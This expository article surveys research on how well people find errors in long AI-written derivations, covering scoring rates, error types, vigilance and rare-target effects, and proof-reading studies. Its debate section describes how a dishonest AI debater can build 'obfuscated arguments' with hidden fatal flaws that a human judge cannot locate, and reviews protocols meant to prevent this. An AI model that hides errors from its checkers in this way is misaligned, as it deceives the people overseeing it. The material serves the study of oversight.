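# How well people find errors in long step-by-step derivations written by AI

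## What it means to check a derivation, and how checking is scored

A derivation is a sequence of written steps meant to establish a result, such as a proof, a calculation or a worked solution. AI language models write derivations to answer questions in mathematics and the sciences. Anyone who wants to rely on the result has to check the derivation, which means judging whether every step holds. A computer program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but many derivations are written in ordinary prose and notation, and a person has to check those.

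Suppose a student asks an AI model for every number x that satisfies 2x(x − 3) = x(x + 1), and gets this reply:

1. The equation is 2x(x − 3) = x(x + 1).
2. Both sides share the factor x, so it cancels, leaving 2(x − 3) = x + 1.
3. Expanding the left side gives 2x − 6 = x + 1.
4. Collecting terms gives x = 7.
5. Substituting back, 2 · 7 · 4 = 56 and 7 · 8 = 56, so x = 7 is the only solution.

The error is in line 2. Cancelling x means dividing by x, which is valid only if x is not zero, but zero solves the original equation. The algebra in lines 3 and 4 is correct. The check in line 5 proves that 7 is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

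A reader can judge the final answer, say that some step is wrong, or name the wrong step, which is called localization. Judging the answer doesn't require reading the steps. Substituting x = 0 makes both sides of the equation zero, so the answer is incomplete. Saying that some step is wrong is a claim about the derivation itself. Localization is harder still, because a reader who notices the missing zero knows there is an error but may wrongly name line 5, where the false word "only" appears.

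Trained annotators agree less often on where an error is than on whether there is one. In a pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six annotators independently marked 18 physics solutions written by AI models. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the error only 43% of the time, or 64% if choices one step apart count as agreement.

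Many studies ask checkers to find the first error, the earliest step that is wrong or unjustified. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of 3,400 AI solutions in which experts marked the errors. It uses the first error because later steps may be valid operations on a wrong value, like lines 3 and 4 above, and whether to call those steps right or wrong is debatable. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts every step that rests on an earlier mistake as incorrect. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues against stopping at the first error, because AI-written proofs often contain a trivial slip some way before the fatal error. Its experts read to the end and separated recoverable errors, such as a slip of notation, from fatal ones.

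Studies also differ on whether a gap in the reasoning counts as an error. The experts in Pandit and colleagues' study gave no credit to a step without sufficient support, while Yeadon and colleagues did not mark a plausible claim as false just because its proof was missing. A reader who flags every gap would therefore seem accurate by the first standard and too quick to flag errors by the second.

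Checking a derivation here means checking the written text. Whether an AI model's written steps record how it computed its answer is a separate question with its own literature. Line 2 is wrong regardless of how the model produced it, and a proof whose steps all hold is valid even if the model reached its answer another way. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also leaves out hidden reasoning and measures how the displayed explanation affects the person who has to judge the answer.

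### Kinds of error

Researchers have sorted the errors in AI derivations many times, into three to ten kinds, and five kinds recur. The school arithmetic examples below come from *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025), and those about inequalities and functions come from *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

- Miscalculation: one third of 9 is 4.
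- False premise: the problem gives 8 solar systems for each planet, and the solution multiplies by 9.
- Invalid inference: a < b and c < d, therefore a − c < b − d. (Try 1 < 2 and 0 < 5.)
- Misapplied theorem: differentiating a function known only to be continuous.
- Missing case or justification: dividing functions into those always positive, always zero and always negative, which leaves out any function that changes sign.

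These types of error can overlap. Cancelling x in the opening example applies a rule outside its conditions and so loses a case, which puts the error under two headings. Zheng and colleagues thought it too hard to sort errors cleanly, so they did not require their annotators to name the type.

One of their test cases shows how a wrong step can look natural when it follows a true statement. The problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The AI model correctly reduces 568° to 208°. It then correctly states that cosine is symmetric about 180°, but wrongly concludes that cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which leads it to 28. The symmetry actually gives cos θ = cos (360° − θ), which leads directly to the correct answer, 152.

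In research-level proofs, errors tend to be in what the proof takes for granted. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) describes proofs that are "fluently wrong", with the fault concentrated in a few unjustified claims that the argument depends on. All eight AI-written proofs audited in the paper failed because of what it calls premise smuggling, which means relying on assumptions without justifying them. Eight proofs are too few to establish how common this is, but such errors are hard for a reader to spot because there may be no visible mistake in any single line.

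### Right answers from wrong steps

A derivation can reach the right answer through a wrong step, so a reader who checks only the answer may approve a method that fails on other problems. If the opening question asked for the largest solution, the same lines would give the right answer, 7, but line 2 would still be wrong. If the minus sign were also changed to a plus, making the equation 2x(x + 3) = x(x + 1), the same method would give −5, but the largest solution is 0.

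A wrong final answer proves that something in the derivation is wrong or missing, but a right one doesn't prove that the derivation is sound. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) went through the right-answer solutions of a small AI model by hand and found six ways in which bad steps had led to right answers. The most common, with 34 of the 131 instances they counted, was leaving a condition unchecked, such as dividing by x without ruling out zero. Sometimes an invalid calculation happens to give the right number, such as reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. In other cases the error doesn't affect the final answer, as when a solution finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the problem asks only for the absolute value. A solution may also check a pattern for n = 1, 2 and 3 and declare it true for all n, or assume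 that a triangle is equilateral when the extreme case happens to be. In what the researchers call miracle steps, the correct value simply appears after some confused working.

AI solutions with the right answer can contain wrong steps even when the model is strong and the problems are hard. On one set of Olympiad-level problems, experts found wrong steps in about half of the AI solutions that had the right answer. For a proof, the final answer doesn't help with checking at all, because the question already states the conclusion.

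### Scoring a reader

Two rates describe how well a person checks. The detection rate is the share of flawed derivations that the reader judges to be flawed. The false alarm rate is the share of sound derivations that the reader judges to be flawed. Balanced accuracy combines them, as the mean of the reader's accuracy on flawed items and on sound ones:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

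Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is easier to understand but often misleading, because it depends on the share of items that contain errors. In the standard example, given by Zhu and colleagues, an AI model is right on 90% of questions. A person who accepts every answer unread then scores 90%, but their detection rate is zero and their balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

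Accuracy can also mislead when most of the solutions are wrong. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed each participant ten solutions, nine of them wrong. Participants judged 73.5% correctly when they read plain text and 85.6% with the best of the interactive displays. A participant who rejected every solution would have scored 90%. The percentages can still be used to compare displays, but they almost entirely measure how often participants detected wrong solutions, and they show very little about false alarms.

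A person relying on a derivation wants to know how likely it is to be wrong after a reader has approved it. That depends on how accurately the reader checks, but it also depends on the base rate, the share of derivations that contain an error before anyone checks them. If 20 out of 100 derivations are flawed, a reader who catches 70% of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones will approve 78 derivations, of which 6, or about 8%, are flawed.

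| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The reader approves 78 derivations, and 6 of them are flawed. The chance of an error after approval is 0.06/0.78, or about 8%, down from 20% before the check. The check has helped a good deal and has not come close to certainty. Rejection is a weaker signal than it looks, since 8 of the 22 rejected derivations were sound. With base rate p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the general formula for the chance of an error after approval is

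p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If half of all derivations are flawed, a derivation that the same reader approves has a 25% chance of being flawed. If only one in fifty is flawed, that chance falls to 0.7%, but seven out of eight derivations the reader rejects are sound. These calculations assume that the reader's rates of catching flawed derivations and wrongly rejecting sound ones stay the same however common flaws are, which may not be true of people.

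Both rates depend on how well a person tells errors from sound work and how readily they report an error on given evidence. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing human checkers with signal detection theory, which separates the first factor, sensitivity, from the second, response bias. A reader can raise the detection rate just by reporting errors more readily. Compare the reader above with a stricter one who catches 90% of flawed derivations and rejects 30% of sound ones. Both have a balanced accuracy of 80%. If one derivation in five is flawed, a derivation the stricter reader approves has only a 3% chance of containing an error, but out of 100 derivations that reader rejects 24 sound ones, while the other rejects 8. Which reader is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a study needs to report both rates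 along with any average of them.

AI checkers show the same trade-off in an extreme form. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tried one strict set of instructions that brought the share of missed errors close to zero for most models, but also made the models more likely to reject correct proofs. As the researchers point out, the low miss rate alone could not show whether a model had found the errors or just rejected most proofs.

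Requiring checkers to locate the error guards against some of this, because a reader who rejects solutions at random will rarely name the right line. Yeadon and colleagues count a success only when the checker both flags a flawed solution and names the correct step. Reporting no error and naming the wrong step count equally as failures. When Kong and colleagues required AI checkers to give sound reasons for their verdicts and locate the errors, average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points.

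Even balanced accuracy can overstate how well someone checks a derivation if they know the correct answer. Of the 237 solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a wrong step somewhere. A checker who only compared final answers would catch the 83, miss the 24 and raise no false alarms, scoring a balanced accuracy of 89% without examining any of the steps.

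The original papers use "positive" and "negative" in different ways. Pandit and colleagues use "true positive" for a correct item that the checker accepts. Naik and colleagues use "false negative" for a flawed proof that the checker accepts, so "positive" in their paper means an error. Mang and colleagues use "false positive" for a solution with a right answer but unsound reasoning.

### Planted and natural errors

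All of these scores require knowing where the errors are, which researchers can ensure by planting an error in a correct derivation. Zhou and colleagues did this with an existing set of school word problems containing nine kinds of error, with 50 problems for each kind. Each participant saw each kind once. Planting errors lets researchers control the solution's length and the error's type and location, and show the same error to different people in different forms. If one group catches the error more often, the form is probably the reason.

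A natural error is one that the AI model made itself. Only natural errors can show how often people miss the mistakes they will meet in practice, but they take a lot of work to study because experts must find them first. The experts can also be wrong. When human annotators and a separate panel of AI models both named a step as wrong in the physics solutions from Yeadon and colleagues, they named the same step only about half the time. If the experts overlook an error, the step is recorded as correct, and a reader who notices the error is scored as raising a false alarm.

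*Mycelium* (2026), a study of tests for detecting false statements by AI, classes a method between the two as semi-natural. Researchers let the model make its own mistakes but create conditions that provoke them, for instance by withholding information that the question requires. The errors are genuine, but the kind that the researchers provoked will be too common among them.

It is unclear how much the choice between real and planted errors matters for human readers. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) directly compares the two for AI models reviewing hardware code, the text from which engineers build circuits. On the same designs, the AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The proposed explanation is that a planted bug changes one visible symbol, whereas a bug written by an AI model sits in code generated to look right. The reviewers rejected correct code at nearly the same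 rate in both cases, 22% and 21%. If people reading derivations behave at all similarly, detection rates measured with planted errors overstate how well they find errors in real use, but this comparison doesn't show that the gap would also be threefold for proofs.

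## Why long derivations and rare errors are hard to check

A person who judges single steps well can still be a poor judge of a long derivation, because small chances of error add up. A simple model shows how quickly. Suppose a derivation has n steps, each step is wrong with probability p, and an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. All n steps are then right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one error is

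1 − (1 − p)^n

If one step in 200 is wrong on average, about 5% of 10-step derivations contain at least one error, compared with about 63% of 200-step derivations.

If 0.5% of steps are wrong and a reader catches 80% of those errors, the reader misses an error in 0.1% of steps. The chance of missing at least one error in a 200-step derivation is therefore 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. When the reader finds nothing wrong, the chance that the derivation contains an error is still about 18%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take a reader who catches 99% of wrong steps.

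Readers are also more likely to wrongly doubt a sound derivation when it is longer. A reader who wrongly doubts 1% of sound steps has a 61% chance of doubting no step in a sound 50-step proof, since 0.99^50 is 0.61. For a sound 200-step proof, the chance is 13%. To accept 95% of sound 200-step proofs, the reader could wrongly doubt no more than one sound step in about 3,900.

| Steps | Derivation contains an error | Reader overlooks an error | Reader clears a sound derivation |
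|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% | 90% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% | 61% |
| 200 | 63% | 18% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 63% | under 0.01% |

A reader who doubts a step can rework it before deciding whether to reject the proof. But in a correct 200-step proof, the reader would wrongly doubt two steps on average, and rechecking each one takes time.

### What the model leaves out

Errors in real derivations aren't independent. A misread condition at the start can make ten later steps wrong, and an AI model may make many mistakes on a problem that is too hard for it and none on an easier one. Suppose half of all derivations are free of errors and the other half have one wrong step in 100. The average error rate is still one step in 200, but only 43% of 200-step derivations contain an error, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent. When errors cluster, assuming independence overstates how many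 derivations are flawed.

Readers' oversights also cluster, which makes extra checking less useful than it seems. Someone who doesn't know that a theorem requires a differentiable function will miss every misuse of it. If a second reader caught 80% of wrong steps independently of the first, the two together would overlook an error in only about 4% of 200-step derivations. If they share blind spots, the second reading may add nothing, leaving the figure at 18%.

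Some errors aren't in any single step. A proof by cases can be correct in every line and still omit a case, such as the functions that change sign in the earlier example. A proof can also establish a slightly different statement from the one in the question, or use a symbol with one meaning on the first page and another on the ninth. A reader who only compares each line with the line before it will miss all of these errors. Checking for consistency requires comparing distant steps, and a 200-step derivation has 19,900 pairs of steps, compared with 1,225 for a 50-step one. Most of those pairs are unrelated, but the reader has to know which ones are related.

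The risk of an error may also vary along the derivation. In Zheng and colleagues' collection of AI solutions, a large share of first errors came within the first few steps. This doesn't show that early steps are riskier, because the solutions averaged only five to nine steps, and when a derivation has several errors, the first tends to come early.

### Attention over a long watch

The model assumes that the reader's skill stays constant from the first step to the last. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied whether people can sustain attention in this way, which they call vigilance. The work began with British airborne radar observers in the Second World War, who missed more signs of submarines the longer they had been on watch. At the Royal Air Force's request, Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with the clock test, in which people watched a pointer move in regular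 steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter on monitoring by military crews, detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. In many later experiments, at least half of the total decline came within the first 15 minutes.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, reports that Mackworth also found the decline was reduced or removed by a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but not by urging people to pay attention. Feedback also helped in a recent experiment, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. The decline in sensitivity over its 18-minute task had an effect size of 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with feedback at intervals.

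Researchers still disagree about whether people who watch for signals over a long period lose sensitivity or just become more reluctant to report a signal. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 42 studies with 138 conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that false alarms in these tasks are often so rare that they can hardly fall any further. If people become more reluctant to report signals, only the drop in correct detections is visible, and it looks like a loss of sensitivity.

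They tested this by asking people to respond to the names of four-legged creatures. For one group they mixed in the names of other creatures, which people were more likely to report by mistake. Comparing responses to only the four-legged creatures and these lures, they found that people had become more reluctant to respond but no less able to tell the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are artefacts of this kind, but reject the claim that the loss is never real. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline in vigilance one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause a central open question.

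People may well tire when checking proofs, but these experiments can't show how much or how soon. We can't assume from the clock test that a mathematician loses a tenth of their accuracy in half an hour, because a double step of the pointer is over in a moment, while a line of algebra stays on the page and readers can set their own pace and look back. Donald Broadbent, another founder of the field, concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time when the signals stay in view. Results for demanding tasks also conflict. One experiment found a steeper decline when people watched three displays instead of one, but others with 6 to 36 sources of signals found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

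### Rare errors

People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each image stays visible until they decide. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported this effect in 2005 in an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). That paper also lists replications with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions.

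Professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. The news summary *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, where cancer is rare, over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The setting also differed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

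The rarity of a particular kind of target seems to matter as well. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these very rare items 27% of the times they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If reading derivations is at all similar, a reader used to finding arithmetic slips in AI solutions might overlook an unusual error, such as a theorem applied outside its conditions.

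*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one (effect size 1.80), while sensitivity barely changed (0.13, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The size of the shift in reluctance is less certain than its direction, because small studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

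The same kind of shift in someone checking derivations would change both rates in the earlier calculations. The reader in those calculations catches 70% of flawed derivations and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. Under the standard model of signal detection, that reader could become more reluctant to object, with no loss of ability, and then catch 50% and wrongly reject 3.5%. This can be rational, because a reluctant reader makes fewer mistakes in total if nearly all derivations are sound.

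Caruso and colleagues found that this shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept reminding them that targets were rare. In some tasks where people judge single items without feedback, they do the opposite, widening a category to include borderline cases as examples of it become rarer. Judging whether a step is justified seems closer to these tasks than to looking for a gun in a suitcase. So a student who keeps finding that the AI model's answers match the answer key may stop questioning its steps, while a paid checker who never learns whether their judgments were right may start objecting to trivial gaps. Both predictions are extrapolations from other tasks.

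Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did: showing people which parts of the image they had not looked at, displaying half of the items at a time, and making people wait before they answer. Having two people search gave mixed results. Asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target eliminated the effect, but it returned when they then had to say whether that item was a target. A similar instruction for derivations would be to name the least convincing step. By analogy, this might direct attention to the right line without improving the final verdict.

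Making targets seem more common has helped people find rare ones. In the main test by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Adding 50 displays with feedback, all or half of which contained a T, improved detection in the other displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. An earlier version of this method raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting cases did not improve sensitivity over the simpler method of having two people screen each image.

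In Becker and colleagues' later experiments, the benefit of adding targets depended on how closely they resembled the real ones. This is a serious obstacle for derivations, because planting sign errors in AI solutions might make readers better at finding sign errors but do little to help them find unjustified assumptions. People also can't plant good imitations of errors they don't expect.

Visual search is nevertheless a better comparison than the clock test. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for radiology, where experts examine complex images that stay in view until they move on. Checking a derivation still differs from visual search, because a person looking for a T will usually recognize it on sight, while a reader can understand every symbol in a false step and still have to work out that it is false. The reluctance to report rare targets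 plausibly carries over to reading, since it depends on what people expect, but the miss rates do not.

### Length in studies of AI derivations

There is little direct evidence on AI derivations. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, solutions to the harder sets of problems were longer, and wrong solutions were usually longer than correct ones. Annotators also agreed less often on the harder problems. But length, difficulty and error rate rise together in this collection, so the data can't show which of them made checking harder.

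*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine experienced users of AI reasoning models, who read an example of a model's written reasoning and tried to find its errors. Many described such reasoning as too long, repetitive and poorly structured. Several could not trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. This suggests that structure may matter as much as the number of steps, but the survey recorded only what users found difficult and did not measure how often they missed errors at different lengths.

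Neither study separates fatigue from difficulty. To do that, researchers would have to place the same flawed passage early in some derivations and late in others, keep the surrounding problem the same, and vary the order in which people read the derivations. If readers missed the passage more often after an hour of work, wherever it appeared, fatigue would be the likely cause. Length would be the cause if even rested readers missed it more often in longer derivations. Until someone measures these effects, the figures in the length model show only what would happen if the rates per step were fixed.

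### Is checking easier than solving?

A common reason for optimism is that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be infeasible for any computer, but anyone can multiply the factors together and compare the result. Proofs seem to have the same advantage, because a proof may take years to discover, but each line follows from earlier ones by a step that a reader can check.

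Annotators' experience suggests that the advantage is smaller in practice. Zheng and colleagues' annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and only had to find errors in existing solutions. They still hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem themselves, which slowed them down and made their labels worse, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. A reader without one may have to solve part of the problem to check the derivation.

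For arguments too long for a person to read, some AI safety researchers hoped to preserve the advantage through debate, in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. A debater who says that a million-step argument is wrong can name the half that contains the flaw, then the quarter, and reach a single step in about 20 rounds. The judge has to check only that step. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard questions this way. Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw.

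In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this assumption had caused trouble in debates between people. A dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must be wrong, but the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

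The simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number created as a factoring challenge. Quick tests can establish that it is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no prime factors picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and that there is none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But a debater who could always identify a false claim could use each answer to halve the range that contains a factor, and would factor the number after about a thousand answers.

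The honest debater presents a proof that the quick test is reliable. The dishonest debater replies that some step must be wrong, but that it's impossible to say which. The two sides look much alike to the judge, because every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If two steps in 1,000 are wrong, checking 50 at random gives only about a 10% chance of finding either.

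Barnes and Christiano concede that this example is too neat. An honest debater could explain that proving a test reliable is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a flaw is stronger evidence in one case than in the other. Their more troubling examples come from physics questions about icebergs, trains on a circular track and a ball on a string. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues from that subclaim, and then repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument either supports a true answer or rests on several false subclaims that sound reasonable, and the debater doesn't need to know which.

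Honest arguments in these debates were also long. The researchers had only partly written out two of them, and one already had more than 20 claims and the other about 30. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect. Even when each claim is 99% certain, the length model gives a conclusion that needs 60 independent claims a certainty of only about 55%.

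These examples show that such arguments are possible, but not how often AI models produce them or people accept them. Such arguments matter most when no one can check everything. Barnes and Christiano accept that an argument is trustworthy if it is short enough for a search to find a single flaw, or if it would remain correct despite a few flaws. A 20-line solution can meet the first condition if the reader can judge each line, but a 500-page proof in which every lemma is essential may meet neither.

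Theorists have since looked for debate rules that deal with the problem. One proposal from 2024 made the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge, but this gave up most of the saving that debate had promised. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a debate in which one AI model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false one and only states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding an error that it can't find itself.

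A drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee a win for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A long chain in which every step is essential can easily be unstable. With 200 independent steps, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the conclusion's probability to 13%. Their work also shows how an error can hide in a definition. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of them found and fixed the mistake.

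*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a stronger guarantee, that following the protocol honestly is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Under the 2025 rules, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. The paper also argues that further progress will require dropping an assumption common to all earlier theory, that human judgment is a black box, so the rules can use people's answers but not how they reach them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, for instance, treat the judge's answers to small questions as the ground truth, so their theorem doesn't show how often a real person would misjudge a single disputed step.

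## How well people check derivations written by other people

Researchers in mathematics education have measured how often readers misjudge a derivation, mostly using arguments of fewer than ten lines. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed eight undergraduates four arguments from earlier students' take-home tests. Each argument was meant to prove that, for any positive whole number n, if n² is a multiple of 3, then so is n. The theorem is true, but only one of the arguments proves it.

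- The sound proof: if n is not a multiple of 3, it has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. Its square is then 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 or 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1, and neither is a multiple of 3.
- The muddled argument: it treats odd and even n² separately for no clear reason, uses n for two different numbers in the equation n² = (3n + 1)², and gets the algebra wrong.
- The gap argument: it writes n · n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n.
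- The reversed argument: it goes straight from "n² is a multiple of 3" to n = 3m, then shows that n² = 9m² is a multiple of 3. This proves the converse of the theorem.

### Students

The eight students were four or five weeks into a course on writing proofs, and their instructor interviewed each for about an hour. On first reading, they gave the correct verdict in 15 of 32 cases, the wrong one in 8, and said they were unsure in 9. By the end of a second reading, after questions from the interviewer, they were right in 26 cases, or 81%.

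Some of that improvement came from a rule change, because students could no longer say they were unsure. Among definite verdicts, accuracy rose from 65% to 81%. The interviewer never told students which arguments were sound, but did explain conventions of proof writing and ask questions such as where a symbol had come from. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the questions and how much from rereading.

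The students' detection rate for flawed arguments rose from 42% to 75%. By the end, every student accepted the sound proof, and all six remaining mistakes came from accepting a flawed argument.

Students mostly checked symbols and algebra. Many spent a long time on the line of the muddled argument that begins n² = (3n + 1)². That line contains four errors, but it doesn't affect whether the argument succeeds, because the next line only repeats an assumption. One student studied the muddled argument for 15 minutes and then accepted it. Another liked the reversed argument and could "see it better than the rest". Only two students recognized that the reversed argument proved the converse, and they were the only two who had proved the theorem themselves before reading. Two students are too few to establish that solving a problem makes someone a better checker, but the result is consistent with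 the trouble that Zheng and colleagues' annotators had with problems they couldn't solve.

In 2005, Lara Alcock and Keith Weber tested 13 mathematics undergraduates with a flawed proof in real analysis, the theory behind calculus. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reports that six students rejected the proof, but only two of them had a valid mathematical reason. The detection rate was 46%, or 15% if only rejections for a valid reason count.

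### Research mathematicians

Weber gave Selden and Selden's four arguments to eight research mathematicians and asked them to think aloud. He then gave them up to four harder arguments from number theory. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students. Each participant read alone at a screen that tracked their eye movements. The table shows how many readers rejected each of the four shared arguments.

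| | Selden and Selden: students, final verdict | Inglis and Alcock: students | Weber: mathematicians | Inglis and Alcock: mathematicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled argument | 5 of 8 | 9 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Reversed argument | 7 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Gap argument | 6 of 8 | 14 of 18 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 12 |
| Sound proof | 0 of 8 | 7 of 18 | 1 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

Every mathematician rejected the muddled argument, the reversed argument, and an invalid proof, used in both studies, that infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. That makes 60 correct rejections out of 60. The students in Inglis and Alcock's study rejected the same three arguments only 48% of the time.

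In the same study, 42% of the mathematicians rejected the sound proof, compared with 39% of the students. Using these figures, balanced accuracy was 79% for the mathematicians and 55% for the students. However, one proof is not enough to estimate a false alarm rate, and some mathematicians objected to how this one was written, including one who complained that its ingredients were in the wrong order. Inglis and Alcock considered the proof's status debatable and did not score anyone's answers as correct or incorrect.

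The perfect detection rate is also limited evidence of how well mathematicians check long derivations. The flawed arguments were short and elementary, and the readers knew they were judging validity. A 2% miss rate would matter over a long derivation, yet mathematicians who missed 2% of such errors, independently of one another, would still have a 30% chance of making 60 correct rejections in a row.

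### The unstated reason between two lines

The mathematicians and students did not differ significantly in how long they took. The mathematicians spent less of their reading time on formulas (45%, compared with 55% for students) and more on the words. They also moved their eyes from one line to another about 50% more often, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines.

Inglis and Alcock think they were looking for warrants. A warrant is the general fact that lets one line follow from another, and authors often leave it out. In the gap argument, the step from "3 divides n · n" to "3 divides n" relies on the fact that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. If we replace 3 with 4, the two lines look just as natural, but the step is false because 4 divides 2 · 2 and not 2. A reader can tell the two versions apart only by asking what justifies the step.

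The researchers tested this explanation by examining eye movements on the false proof about primes. They decided which lines needed a warrant to connect them with the line before, then counted how often readers looked back one line and returned. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times on average where a warrant was needed than where it wasn't, and students 5.0 more times. The difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, and it comes from a single proof. Eye movements also don't show why people look where they do. Students, too, looked back more where a warrant was needed, so they may have noticed that something was missing but put less effort into finding it.

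The false proof depends on the claim that every number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. The claim is true of 5, so someone who tried only that number would accept it, but it is false of 9, whose only prime factor is 3, which leaves remainder 3.

Mathematicians do sometimes rely on examples in this way. Weber counted 225 occasions on which a participant read a statement that needed judging. They accepted 122 immediately without comment, rejected 20, and could not decide on 6. In the other 77 cases they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the statement:

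- 15 times they worked out a proof of the step.
- 33 times they used an informal argument.
- 19 times they relied on examples, including 6 failed searches for a counterexample and 2 checks of a single case.
- 10 times they did something else.

One mathematician accepted that 3^a + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 for every even a, after trying a = 2. The claim is true, and all eight mathematicians caught the false claim about primes, so checking with examples did no visible harm here. But this method depends on choosing good examples, and participants said their knowledge of number theory guided their choice. One said he could trust his intuition about whether an argument would work in his own field, but had to check every step in an unfamiliar one.

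### Whether experts skim first

Seven of the eight mathematicians in Weber's study worked out the structure of an argument, such as whether it was a proof by contradiction, before they checked individual lines. Several said they usually read through a proof quickly to get the overall picture and then went back for the details.

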